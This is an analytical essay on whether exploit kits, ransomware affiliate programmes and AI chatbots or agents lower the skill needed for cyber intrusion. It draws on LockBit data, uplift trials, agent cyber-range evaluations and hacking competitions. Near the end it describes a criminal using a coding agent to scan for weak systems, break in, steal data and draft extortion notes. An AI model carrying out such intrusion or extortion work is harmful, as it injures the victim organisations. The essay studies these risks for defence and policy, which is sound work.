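Russian police arrested Blackhole's author, Dmitry Fedotov, who called himself "Paunch", in early October 2013. Malwarebytes' *Blackhole exploit kit author reportedly arrested, changes already noticeable* (2013) reported that an attack file he normally updated once or twice a day had not changed for at least four days. The company expected the kit to become useless to customers who rented it from him. Those who hosted their own copy could keep it working, but only "if savvy enough".

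Many of Fedotov's customers seem to have found alternatives after his arrest. Within days, Malwarebytes reported that the gang spreading the Reveton ransomware had already left the Cool kit for another. Others switched from infected websites to spam, according to Group-IB. The associate who had bought exploits for Fedotov announced a budget of $450,000 to build a replacement. In April 2016 a Moscow court convicted seven people, and KrebsOnSecurity (2016) reported that Fedotov received seven years in a penal colony.

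Angler, by then the leading kit, disappeared on about 7 June 2016. The security company Check Point reported that month that a rival kit, Neutrino, was already delivering the same malware. Neutrino's developer had raised the rent from $3,500 to $7,000 a month. Beginners were unlikely to pay that much, which suggests that the leading kits' customers were by then mainly established criminals. Another kit, Nuclear, served 15 attackers at once and distributed more than 110,000 samples of the Locky ransomware in one month. A few customers could therefore do a lot of damage, so infections could rise without an increase in the number of attackers.

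Both episodes could have shown how skilled the customers were. Those with some skill or good contacts could have switched to another kit or method, while those who relied entirely on one seller might have given up. But the reports describe what happened to the malware and a few well-known gangs, not how many customers stopped.

### Why the kits declined

No later kit held Angler's position for long. Recorded Future's *Exploit Kits, Though in Decline, Remain Powerful Tool for Delivering Malware* (2020) found that activity around three later kits peaked in 2017 and 2018, and that the number of new kits fell by about half in 2018. The company, which monitors criminal forums, says the reason for the fall is unknown but suggests several causes, including safer browsers, the arrests of developers and a shift towards selected targets. It gives most weight to the growing trade in access to company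 networks, because criminals who can buy access to an organisation have less need to infect chance visitors to a website. The decline may also be smaller than it appears, since some developers had moved to private sales that outsiders couldn't see.

Software updates probably hurt the kits because most of their attacks were old. Dark Reading's *Attackers Crib Exploit Code, But Net Benefit For Defenders* (2013) described an analysis of 18 exploits used by the 20 leading kits, which found that the crucial code in each came from a security researcher, a security firm's blog or an earlier espionage campaign. Allodi found that when a kit was the first product on the Russian forum to include an exploit, the flaw had been public for a median of 294 days. A browser that updates automatically would normally have fixed such a flaw months earlier. Team Cymru observed in 2011 that people who kept their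 software up to date were generally immune to these attacks.

That makes automatic updates a very plausible cause of the decline, although neither Allodi nor Recorded Future measured their effect separately. The evidence about changes to add-ons is more direct. New exploits for Java fell sharply on the Russian forum after 2013, when the main browsers began to block add-ons and a Java update tightened the default security settings. Users didn't have to do anything, so these changes protected even people who had never thought about exploit kits.

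Flash lasted longer, until Adobe withdrew it at the end of 2020. Trend Micro's *Exploits as a Service* (2016) had identified it as the software that exploit kits attacked most often, and counted more than a billion systems with it installed. Its withdrawal came too late to have started the kits' decline, but it removed one of their last big targets. A 2020 campaign was still attacking Internet Explorer and Flash through already patched flaws, so it could only infect people who had not updated.

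Recorded Future says the surviving sellers also usually accepted no more than 25 to 30 clients, for security reasons, and checked each applicant's reputation and technical skills. The same report describes kits as an easy way for "lower tier" criminals to get started. Both statements could be true of different kits, but complete beginners would get little from a seller who tests applicants' skill.

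### Who the customers were

The figure of more than 1,000 customers shows a large market for rented attacks, but not how many of those customers lacked technical skill or how many would otherwise have stayed out of cybercrime. A researcher would need both numbers to count new attackers. Grier and colleagues studied malware and web addresses, Allodi studied advertisements and prices, and van Wegberg and colleagues studied listings and reviews. None of them measured the buyers' skill. *Malware and Exploits on the Dark Web* predicts that such services will attract more "technically illiterate criminals", but offers no data on customers.

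The indirect evidence is mixed. Sellers designed their products for non-technical customers, and probably would not have kept doing so if none had been buying. But a customer still had to obtain visitors and malware and turn the infections into money. Most of Blackhole's customers used it to spread Zeus and Citadel, according to KrebsOnSecurity. These programs steal from bank accounts, so the customers also needed a way to cash out. The major clients whom police arrested with Fedotov included well-known criminals, but this is weak evidence about the other customers, because police have good reason to pursue the most prominent people first.

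Perhaps the most plausible explanation is that kits brought in people who were new to hacking but not to crime, whom Team Cymru called "non-technical fraudsters". Someone who knew how to move stolen money but couldn't attack a browser could now do both. If there were many such people, then kits lowered the technical skill needed and increased the number of attackers, as Schneier's argument requires. But most of the new attackers would already have been criminals, so the precedent would offer less support for the idea that agents will turn large numbers of ordinary people into intruders.

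A seller's records could help show whether exploit kits enabled less skilled people to attack. Customers' requests for help would give some idea of their skill, and their earlier forum activity or police records would show whether they were new to crime. Group-IB says it traced the control panels of different Blackhole clients and analysed Fedotov's messages and customer support. Its published account gives the total number of customers but doesn't break it down by skill or experience.

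## What ransomware affiliate programmes changed

Much more is publicly known about the customers of LockBit, for several years one of the largest suppliers of ransomware, than about Blackhole's. British police took over LockBit's systems in February 2024 and published figures on how its affiliates had fared, and in May 2025 an unidentified hacker released the database of a later version. LockBit's affiliates broke into networks and extorted the owners, so they had to do considerably more than an exploit kit's customers did.

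### What the operator supplied

Oosthoek, Cable and Smaragdakis (2022), in *A Tale of Two Markets*, gathered data on about 13,500 ransom payments and found two parallel markets, one for commodity ransomware and one for ransomware rented to affiliates. Cable, Gray and McCoy (2024), in *Showing the Receipts*, credit the rental market with a shift away from a fairly small number of operators who infected individual devices opportunistically. Affiliates instead planned attacks on particular organisations and based their ransom demands on the victim's revenue.

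The operator of a ransomware affiliate programme writes the ransomware and runs a website, called a panel, where affiliates create a separate copy, or build, for each victim. Forescout, a security company, says these panels typically also provide a place to negotiate with victims and storage for stolen data. The operator also runs the leak site, where the gang publishes stolen files.

CISA (2023), the United States government's cyber security agency, attributed part of LockBit's success to a "simplified, point-and-click interface" that let people with less technical skill deploy ransomware. *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, a study of LockBit's leaked database by Gray, Manatova and colleagues, supports this. It found that affiliates who created a ransomware build typically made their first within about seven hours of opening an account. But affiliates deploy ransomware late in an attack, when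 they are already inside the network.

### What the affiliate still had to do

*Ransomware* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2022) divides an attack into ten steps, from developing the malware to laundering the ransom. A programme like LockBit's handled the development and supplied the encryption software and a way to communicate with the victim. The affiliate had to do the rest, from breaking in and moving through the network to laundering the money.

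Some operators taught their affiliates how to carry out attacks. A 2021 leak from the Conti group, which Forescout describes as revealing the group's tactics and hierarchy, included training material for the people who carried out its attacks. Conti would have had little need for this material if its software had carried out the attacks on its own. The material also suggests that Conti accepted people who were still learning, so a programme could make it easier to become an affiliate without making an intrusion much easier to complete.

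Affiliates could avoid most of the difficult steps by choosing simpler targets. Criminals using eCh0raix, another rented ransomware, encrypted only network storage devices and made the same demand of every victim. Meurs and colleagues found ten such attacks in Dutch police files, with an average demand of €750, compared with about €6.6 million in 19 attacks using Conti's ransomware. A person with little skill could therefore take part in ransomware, but for little money per victim.

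How operators and affiliates divided the ransom gives some idea of whose work was scarcer. LockBit's operator took 20% and left the affiliate 80%. Cable and colleagues found that, across many groups, affiliates tended to keep a larger percentage of larger ransoms. If almost anyone could have done the affiliate's job, operators would probably have kept more. The split is only a rough measure of skill, though, because affiliates paid their own costs and an operator could collect from many of them at once.

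Part of the affiliate's job was not technical. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Houba, Meurs and colleagues, 2025) attributes the rise of ransomware to worsening outcomes for victims in negotiations, not to innovative attacks, and says that the average payment has grown by almost 20,000% since 2018. Someone good at judging what a company would pay could have been a successful affiliate without much hacking skill, if somebody else got him into the network.

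### Buying the missing skill

Brokers sold access to victims' networks, and LockBit's administrator seems to have been a customer. Trend Micro's *Unveiling the Fallout* describes two brokers who complained on criminal forums that they had lost money dealing with him. A third advertised access in 2024 but refused to sell to anyone from LockBit.

A buyer of access still has to explore the network, and some affiliates seem to have looked for people to do that too. Trellix's *Inside the LockBit's Admin Panel Leak* tentatively links two login names from the 2025 database to people seeking "pentesters", the criminals' term for those who break into networks. It links another login name to someone selling access.

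An affiliate account may therefore have belonged to a team, and its owner may have been an organiser with little technical skill. Such a person could take part by hiring a team, but the team would still need skilled members. LockBit's rules allowed for teams. According to Searchlight Cyber's *LockBit in its Own Words* (2025), the checks for the standard programme considered an applicant's team members, reputation on forums, work for other programmes and payments already obtained. Applicants typically also had to deposit one bitcoin. A beginner with no record of successful crime would have found it hard to get in.

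### How far LockBit's 194 affiliates got

The National Crime Agency used data from LockBit's own systems to identify 194 affiliates who had used the group's services up to February 2024 (*LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, May 2024).

| Stage reached | Affiliates | Share of all affiliates | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined | 194 | 100% | |
| Built at least one attack | 148 | 76% | 76% |
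| Negotiated with a victim | 119 | 61% | 80% |
| Received a ransom | at most 80 | 41% | 67% |

Up to 114 affiliates, or 59%, therefore earned nothing, although the agency says they had paid thousands to join. Of these, 46 never built an attack, 29 built at least one but never negotiated, and 39 negotiated with victims but apparently received no money.

The agency treats negotiation as proof that an affiliate had deployed ransomware. At least 61% of affiliates therefore completed the technical part of one or more attacks, with or without hired help. Most had passed LockBit's checks, so this high proportion is weak evidence of how an ordinary beginner would have done.

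The figures probably understate the affiliates' success somewhat. Trend Micro found several accounts in the list that seemed to exist only for testing. It also found that 20 affiliates had joined in December 2023, about two months before the police operation, so they had little time to earn anything. Leaving out all 20 and about ten possible test accounts would raise the share who were paid to 49% at most. Some affiliates may also have taken payments that LockBit's systems didn't record. But only LockBit's administrator could supply the decryption tool, so private deals would mostly have involved victims paying to keep stolen data secret.

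The agency cites one very active affiliate who attacked a children's hospital in December 2022. LockBit apologised and announced that it had expelled the attacker, but the affiliate stayed in the programme until the takedown, building 127 attacks, negotiating with 50 victims and receiving several ransoms.

LockBit's affiliates built more than 7,000 attacks between June 2022 and February 2024, an average of about 47 for each of the 148 who built any. They negotiated with at least 2,110 victims, or about 18 for each affiliate who negotiated. The hospital attacker was nearly three times as active as the average on both measures, but built less than 2% of all the attacks. Activity was therefore uneven, but these figures do not show whether a handful of affiliates did most of it. Figures for each affiliate's attacks or income would show this, but the agency has not published them.

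### The takedown

The operation in February 2024 gave police control of LockBit's services and leak site. By May, according to the National Crime Agency, active affiliates had fallen to 69 and monthly attacks in Britain by 73%. The agency judged that later attacks appeared to be the work of "less sophisticated affiliates" and had less impact.

LockBit probably lost fewer working criminals than the fall from 194 to 69 affiliates suggests. The larger number includes everyone the agency identified up to the takedown, even people who never attacked anyone. Trend Micro reports that after the takedown, LockBit's administrator searched for infiltrators and removed affiliates who had no ransom payments. No more than 80 affiliates had received a ransom payment, so these removals could explain most of the fall.

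That kind of purge should have left LockBit with its more successful affiliates. If the agency is right that those who remained were less sophisticated, many of the most capable must have left by choice, and they had plenty of other programmes to join.

The agency was judging the results of its own operation, but other evidence from the months after the takedown also suggests a weaker group. Trend Micro found one attack, about a week after the takedown, with a ransom demand of only $2,800, and thought it might be the work of a minor affiliate who needed cash. More than two-thirds of the 95 victims that LockBit posted on its new leak site were old ones.

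After somebody leaked the software for building LockBit's ransomware in September 2022, people outside the programme could use it too. Computer Weekly's *Unmasked* reported in 2024 that small-time criminals were still deploying old leaked builds "without much success". One would expect this if the encryption software was the easy part of the work, but the report gives only a general impression, and nobody has published a success rate for these attackers.

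### A programme open to almost anyone

In December 2024 LockBit's administrator opened a "Lite" panel to anyone who paid $777. He claimed that newcomers could start work within five minutes, and promised a more advanced panel to those who proved to be experienced penetration testers. Searchlight Cyber found that LockBit also advertised the offer to its victims. Several of the victims' representatives expressed interest, but it is unclear whether any joined.

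LockBit's cheap offer attracted few users, which suggests that cost and vetting had not been keeping large numbers of people out. Gray and colleagues found almost 3,700 invitation records in the database, each with its own payment address, but only 75 users. The system seems to have created a record whenever someone followed an invitation link, so many of the records may represent curious visitors or repeated clicks. However, LockBit's reputation was poor by then, and two leading criminal forums had banned its administrator, so a cheap offer from a more trusted group might have attracted more people.

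Of the 75 users, 54 created a build (72%), 35 negotiated with a victim (47%) and 10 received a payment (13%). A similar share, 76%, created a build in the earlier programme. The gap between the two programmes widened at each later stage, and the share who received a payment was about a third of the earlier programme's maximum of 41%.

The easier entry requirements may explain part of this, but the two groups differ in other ways. The later affiliates had less time to succeed, because the leaked records cover just over four months and the police figures cover about 20. LockBit was also less trusted, and victims may have been less willing to pay a group whose decryption tools sometimes failed.

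Gray and colleagues count 1,183 ransomware builds and say that only 156 led to a successful attack. They suggest that the reason was a lack of talent, since they think a successful attack required technical expertise. But they note that affiliates typically made several builds for one victim, to suit different systems. Many of the unused builds may therefore have been spares or tests, so the ratio is a poor measure of how often affiliates tried to break in and failed.

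A single ransom made up 86% of the roughly $2.46 million the affiliates received, a far larger share than the hospital attacker had of the earlier attacks. In Trellix's list of payments by affiliate, one person collected eight, worth roughly $245,000 in total, mainly from companies in Taiwan. Six of the ten affiliates who got paid received $10,000 or less each over the whole period, before paying LockBit its 20%.

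The database also contains LockBit's labels for its users, which included "newbies", "pentesters", "scammers" and "verified". All five verified affiliates named by Trellix appear in its list of those who got paid, compared with only five of the other 70 users. This is the clearest sign in the records that established affiliates did better than the rest. But the administrator may have verified people after they had brought him money, so it doesn't prove that skill made the difference. Three of the verified affiliates also earned very little, with ransoms of about $1,500 to $3,600.

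Researchers disagree about how inexperienced the Lite users were. Searchlight Cyber describes the panel as a lower tier whose affiliates had to wait for a "boss" or "tech support" to provide decryption tools, and infers that LockBit did not trust novices. But according to Gray and colleagues, LockBit had advertised the same arrangement since 2020, so it is weak evidence about the Lite users in particular. Trellix thinks the only real difference from the full panel was automatic registration, because verified affiliates also used the Lite panel and some of them attacked valuable targets.

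### Why most affiliates earned nothing

Even a competent affiliate can earn nothing if victims refuse to pay. Meurs and colleagues found that 21% of victims had paid in 353 ransomware attacks on organisations recorded in Dutch police files, mostly from 2019 to mid-2022. If each victim has a 21% chance of paying, independently of the others, an affiliate who attacks three organisations has a 49% chance of earning nothing, and one who attacks ten has a 9% chance. Some of the 39 LockBit affiliates who negotiated without success may have attacked too few organisations.

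The true share of victims who pay is probably higher, because those who pay may be less willing to go to the police. *Ransomware Economics*, by Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, also used cases from a company that helps victims respond to attacks. The Record, a news site, reported that 28% of the 430 victims in that research had paid. The median ransom was €35,000, but a few very large payments raised the average to just over €431,000.

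An attacker's skill, as well as luck and the victim's preparations, affects whether the victim needs to pay. In the police files, 6% of victims who could fully restore their data from backups paid, compared with 48% of those whose backups had become unusable after the attack. An affiliate who encrypted a company's files but missed its backups would reach the negotiation stage but probably not be paid.

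Meurs and colleagues also used the police files to compare attackers who used a ransomware service with those who did not. They found that service users demanded larger ransoms and that their victims reported larger losses, but the victims were not significantly more likely to pay. The comparison is tentative because in 51% of cases the files didn't show whether the attackers had used a service, so the researchers estimated the missing data statistically. They also counted other kinds of collaboration between criminal groups as use of a service.

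Higher ransom demands fit better with programmes that helped capable criminals attack larger companies than with programmes that brought in many beginners. Aleksandr Ryzhenkov, a senior member of the Russian group Evil Corp, already had the skills to help develop its WastedLocker ransomware around 2020. Britain's National Crime Agency says he became a LockBit affiliate in 2022, created ransomware builds against at least 60 victims and tried to extort $100 million, Computer Weekly reported.

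Affiliates also moved between programmes, so adding up their memberships would count some people twice. The 20 who joined LockBit in December 2023 did so when police had disrupted a rival, ALPHV, and LockBit was openly recruiting its affiliates. Trellix found people on the 2025 panel who had worked with another group, RansomHub.

Even so, affiliate programmes almost certainly increased the number of people who took part in ransomware attacks. LockBit alone had up to 194 affiliates, most of whom did not need to write the software they used. Total ransom payments also rose, from $220 million in 2019 to $1.1 billion in 2023, according to estimates from the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis, cited by Cable and colleagues. But the average payment grew for much of that period, so the increase came partly from larger ransoms and does not show how many attackers were new.

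The published figures don't show how many affiliates failed for lack of skill. An affiliate who never got into a network may look the same in LockBit's records as one whose victim detected and removed him. Some of the 46 who never built an attack may have lost interest, or joined only to watch the group. An AI agent might have helped affiliates who got stuck inside a network, but it could have done much less for one whose victims had backups out of his reach and were prepared to lose the stolen data.

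## What novices achieve in tests, with chatbots and with agents

Records such as LockBit's leave the role of skill unclear, but researchers can study it directly by recruiting people, giving some of them AI and seeing who completes a practice intrusion. RAND did this in its chatbot trial, but its later test of an agent had no such participants.

### The chatbot trial

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned the trial to find out how much AI helps people who are not expert attackers. Aguirre and colleagues ran it from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants, half of them in a control group without AI. The challenges formed three end-to-end attack chains and covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

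Participants with AI had eight hours and used some of the leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Claude models. The models served as chatbots, so participants had to carry out the advice themselves.

On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants, some of whom had a cybersecurity background. Aguirre and colleagues think this may be an example of "skill-levelling", in which AI helps the least skilled people most. On the harder chains, almost everyone failed, with or without AI.

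Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. The researchers call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the chatbot gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, without making them much better at the later questions. This help could increase the number of people who attempt intrusions, but it does less to lower the skill required if they still get stuck later. The researchers advise companies to prepare for attackers who persist longer.

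Among people who completed a challenge, novices were also 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, although neither result was statistically significant. These figures exclude everyone who failed, so if AI helped some weaker people to finish slowly, their times would have lowered the AI group's average speed and hidden part of the benefit.

Half of the participants with AI had a request refused at least once, and 40% of those, about a fifth of everyone with AI, needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the uplift from chatbots with their safeguards on, and its results might have been different without them.

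### What an insignificant result can rule out

A statistically insignificant result means that a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance. The chatbots may still have helped, because a fairly large benefit could go undetected in a trial of 157 people.

Suppose, for illustration, that 80 of the participants were novices, divided equally between working with and without AI. If 8 of the 40 without AI and 15 of the 40 with it completed the easiest chain, the uplift would be 17.5 percentage points, close to what RAND found. The usual 95% confidence interval, a range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, would run from about −2 to +37 points. So the chatbots might have made no difference or nearly tripled the novices' completion rate.

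To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 20% to 38%, researchers would need about 96 novices in each group. RAND had fewer participants than that in total. Detecting a 5-point rise from a completion rate of about 50% would take roughly 1,500 people in each group. The apparent advantage of novices over technical participants is even less certain, because it combines the chance errors in both estimates.

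If all of the roughly 78 people with AI had attempted one of the harder chains and two had completed it, the true completion rate would be unlikely to exceed about 9%. The trial is therefore good evidence that the chatbots of 2025 did not enable most people to complete a difficult attack in a day, but poor evidence that they gave beginners no help with an easy one.

Any such result also depends on what the control group could use. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), who examine how researchers run these trials, define a human uplift study as one that measures AI's effect on performance "relative to a status quo". For cybercrime, the status quo would include the scripts and forum advice already available to beginners.

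### The same challenges with an agent

In June 2026 Sperisen and colleagues published their re-test. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with two newer models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

| | Chatbot trial | Agent re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Person at the keyboard | Novices and technical participants | RAND researchers |
| Models | Leading models of 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
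| Who carried out the steps | The participant | The agent |
| Time | Eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody finished | The agent solved all of them |

The agent's model usage cost less than $20 across all the challenges. The researchers stress that anyone could use these models, at a time when most public attention was on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model to which Anthropic had restricted access.

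In one case, a model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same target. An agent might do the same on a real system whose owner had not fully cleaned up after an earlier break-in. But because of this head start, the times and costs may make the agent look slightly better than it was.

### Newer models or the ability to retry

RAND has not reported how novices do on the challenges when they use the newer models as chatbots, or how the older models do as agents. Those results would help separate the effect of newer models from that of delegation. Other research suggests that both effects mattered.

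*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that the software around a model affects how well it performs. With permission, the researchers had ten professionals and several agents look for vulnerabilities in a university network of about 8,000 machines, and scored them on how difficult and how serious their findings were. GPT-5, which was also in RAND's trial, came last when it ran in an existing agent called CyAgent. It outscored five of the ten professionals when it ran in ARTEMIS, software the researchers wrote to divide the work among several agents and keep them going for hours. A version of ARTEMIS that combined several other models outscored nine of the professionals.

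So a model that had barely helped RAND's participants with the harder chains could do professional work when it ran its own commands inside good software. But the tasks differed, and the scores come from very few runs. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5 did about as well with ARTEMIS (48.6% solved) as with CyAgent (45.9%). Sophisticated software seems to help most on large, messy networks. On short puzzles like RAND's, even a simple agent may provide most of the benefit, but Lin and colleagues did not test a person copying commands from a chatbot.

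Agents may also help novices by continuing to try when an attempt fails. AISI has found that agents can solve harder tasks when evaluators let them use more computing power. A novice using a chatbot has to keep going herself, copying each error message into the chat.

The models were improving quickly too. AISI measures progress by how long the cyber tasks a model can complete would take human experts. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of task a leading model could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the length would have slightly more than tripled between August 2025, RAND's date for its chatbots, and April 2026, its date for the agent. With an improvement of that size, a chain that the older models could not complete might take only an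 hour.

A later AISI result is consistent with this. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved its hardest practice network in every completed run, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. All three worked as agents, so the ability to run commands and retry was not enough by itself.

### Whether a novice would get the same result

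Sperisen and colleagues conclude that people with no security expertise could now solve all the challenges if they can install Claude Code. No novices took part in the re-test, so this is an inference. It is a reasonable one, because the prompts were simple and a novice who typed the same words should get much the same result.

But the researchers may have contributed more than their prompts. They knew that the challenges had solutions, so they had reason to keep going. They could also tell that a process had hung and was not just slow. A novice might stop an agent that was about to succeed, or believe it when it wrongly reported success. Practice challenges also come with a target and a goal, which a real attacker has to choose.

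Evidence from other kinds of work suggests that knowing the subject still matters when using an agent. In a study of how people use Claude Code, Anthropic found that experts in the subject of a task succeeded more often and recovered more easily from errors and misunderstandings. Coding skill made less difference. If intrusion is similar, an experienced attacker would get more out of an agent than a programmer who knows nothing about security, though the programmer might still get enough help to break into a weak system.

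Anthropic also reports that some of its engineers, who had no formal security training, asked Mythos Preview to find vulnerabilities that would let an attacker run programs on someone else's computer. They left it running overnight and had a complete, working exploit in the morning. Formal security training is therefore not always necessary. But these engineers had an AI company's best model and presumably colleagues who could help, and Anthropic does not say how often such attempts failed, so their success does not show what an ordinary beginner could expect.

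As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomised trial that gave agents to security novices. AISI lists dozens of its own evaluations, and none is such a trial. A trial that gave one group an agent and another group the same model as a chatbot would test the claim about novices and show how much of the gain comes from delegation.

### One novice with an agent

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026), from the University of Klagenfurt in Austria, came closest to such a trial, but with only one novice. It followed a computer science student for almost a year as she learned to use CAI, an open-source hacking agent. Beforehand, she had taken only one university course in security and had never tried a capture-the-flag challenge. However, she had about six years' experience of operating and engineering computer systems, and she was one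 of the paper's two authors.

After practising on beginner challenges from another competition, she attempted five from the Austria Cybersecurity Challenge and solved four, including one rated hard. She failed the fifth, a cryptography puzzle of medium difficulty, after ten hours and twenty attempts. The agent mostly used Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7, and Sonnet 3.7 was also in RAND's trial.

Schachner and Wachter compared her with 29 people who had tried the same competition's challenges and answered an online survey. They placed her within the range of intermediate competitors on several of the challenges. The comparison is very rough because respondents reported their own times and only four to eighteen of them gave results for each challenge. On the hard challenge, two of the four respondents had succeeded.

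Her slowest success was a beginner's challenge that took her seven hours. The survey respondents had solved it in an average of 1.8 hours. The agent could not use a debugging program correctly, so she had to work out a value by hand. Her experience with computers probably helped, and someone without it might have been stuck. According to the paper, her rapid progress may reflect skills she already had.

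She generally tried more approaches than the survey respondents and spent less time on each. She said that before the study she hadn't known how or where to start, and that the agent gave her an overview and broke the problems into small steps. This resembles the early-stage uplift in RAND's trial, except that with an agent she usually finished the problems as well. She also learned some basic skills and could then do beginner-level tasks alone. People who use agents to break into computers may therefore not stay novices for long, if they pay attention to what the agent is doing.

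### Competition teams with agents

Hacking competitions have supplied far more data on people using agents, though without random assignment. In November 2025, the cybersecurity training company Hack The Box held one called NeuroGrid, in which teams had 72 hours to attempt 36 challenges. The company's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 that did not.

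The company calculates that the AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams. Part of the gap comes from teams that solved nothing. Of the AI teams, 87 (73%) solved at least one challenge, compared with 441 (46%) of the human-only teams. Among teams that solved at least one, the AI teams solved 27% of the challenges and the human-only teams 16%, a ratio of 1.7. This lower ratio excludes teams that lost interest after trying one challenge without solving it, while the 3.2 figure counts them as failures.

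AI teams' advantage in the number of challenges solved was smaller among higher-ranked teams, falling from 3.2 times across all teams to 2.84 in the top quarter and 1.69 in the top 5%. Agents seem to have increased the number of challenges solved most among weaker teams. But the strongest teams gained most in speed, with AI teams in the top 5% solving challenges about four times as fast as human-only teams. Lower-ranked AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams and often got stuck in unproductive loops, according to *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026).

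Sources disagree on whether the AI teams were faster overall. Hack The Box reports that they were 43% faster across all teams that solved anything, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes them as marginally slower on average. Hack The Box used median times, so a few very long attempts could explain the difference.

Whether agents help strong or weak teams more therefore depends on what one measures. Speed helps an attacker who wants as many victims as possible, but whether a beginner finishes at all matters more for judging how much skill an intrusion requires.

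But the rankings do not measure how skilled the teams were before the competition. The company ranked teams by their results, so beginners with an excellent agent would have counted as elite. If it took the top 5% of each group separately, the elite comparison includes only six AI teams. Teams chose whether to use an agent and which one, and those able to set one up were probably more skilled to begin with. Hack The Box also has an interest in its conclusion that companies should train their staff to work with AI.

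The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32. There were three challenges that no AI team solved. These results are a year old and come from older models than those in RAND's re-test, so they are a poor guide to what agents can't do today.

At the company's 2026 event, 17 of the top 25 teams and 33 of the top 100 had registered an AI agent, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. Only 54 teams had registered one, so more than half of them finished in the top 100. But the agents' accounts submitted only 4.2% of all correct answers. Good teams seem to have added agents to what they were already doing, while weaker teams mostly didn't bring one. If criminals behave the same way, the most skilled will adopt agents first, even though beginners might have more to gain.

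### What practice targets leave out

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the player knows which machine to attack and that there is a way in. Lin and colleagues argue that such challenges are often unlike real operations. They write that most real breaches come from reusing stolen passwords, combining several configuration mistakes, tricking users or exploiting unpatched systems, and happen in networks full of irrelevant detail.

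Competition challenges can be easier than real intrusions, but they can also be harder, because organisers design them to be difficult, while a neglected server may have been vulnerable for years to something simple. In the university network, all ten professionals found at least one critical vulnerability, even though the university required regular scans and strict patching. ARTEMIS also found real vulnerabilities there with GPT-5, which had solved fewer than half of the Cybench puzzles. A novice's agent could therefore fail at a competition and still get into a real company.

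AISI has tried to overcome some of these limits by building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several machines. Ghanem explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (February 2025) that capture-the-flag tests were too simple and represented defensive monitoring poorly. The early ranges still had much the same weakness, because they began with the attacker already in the network and, as AISI acknowledged, had no active defenders.

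In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these ranges, a small and weakly defended company network. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, AISI noted that the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off security alerts. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

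Zero Energy, the range that the two OpenAI models solved, was a more serious test. It simulated a company that does sensitive commercial research, with a network divided into corporate, management and research areas. AISI gave the models only an objective. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to gain administrative control of the research area. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. Both devised techniques that AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

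Nobody guided the models, so the human contributed only a sentence or two of instructions and a few hundred dollars, which a novice could easily provide. But AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, which a member of the public cannot simply do, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, and one of Windows' built-in protections was off.

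The range had automatic protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to investigate and respond. On a real network, staff might have noticed the attacker during those 15 hours and shut them out. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes a type of contest that could test this, in which agents attack and defend at the same time and must keep their own systems running. These contests pit agents against each other, so they would need to include human novices and human defenders to show whether agents lower the skill needed for intrusion.

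AISI's engineers used agents to look for weaknesses in the institute's own cloud systems. Methods that took more human work, such as guiding the agent as it went along, produced more conclusive results, so expertise still helped. A basic alerting system missed the agents, but more advanced monitoring flagged their repeated attempts to obtain credentials and some unexpected traffic. A novice who had left the technical steps to an agent would probably not know that it had raised an alarm.

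## Real intrusions in which an agent did the technical work

A real network has owners who may notice a break-in, and a real attacker wants something from it. But nobody tests the attacker's skill beforehand, so investigators have to infer it from whatever messages and files they find. To judge whether a case is evidence about the minimum skill an intrusion needs, one has to know how skilled the attacker was, what evidence there is of that skill, what the agent did, what the attacker still had to do, and what the result was.

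### Capable operators who did more

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data and threaten to publish it. Anthropic believes the operation may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services.

The agent did much of the technical work. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems to find weak ones, helped during live break-ins and extracted the data. It also read the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Demands started at $75,000 and occasionally exceeded $500,000. Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid.

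The operator seems to have been skilled. Anthropic calls the operation sophisticated, and the operator had given Claude written guidance on preferred methods, although the agent made many of the decisions about how to get in and what to take. According to OODAloop, Jacob Klein, who led Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that a "sophisticated actor" could now do alone what might once have needed a team. The written guidance doesn't prove skill, since a beginner could copy such a document or have an AI model write it. If Klein is right about the operator, though, the case shows how much more one skilled criminal can do with an agent, but not that a beginner could do the same.

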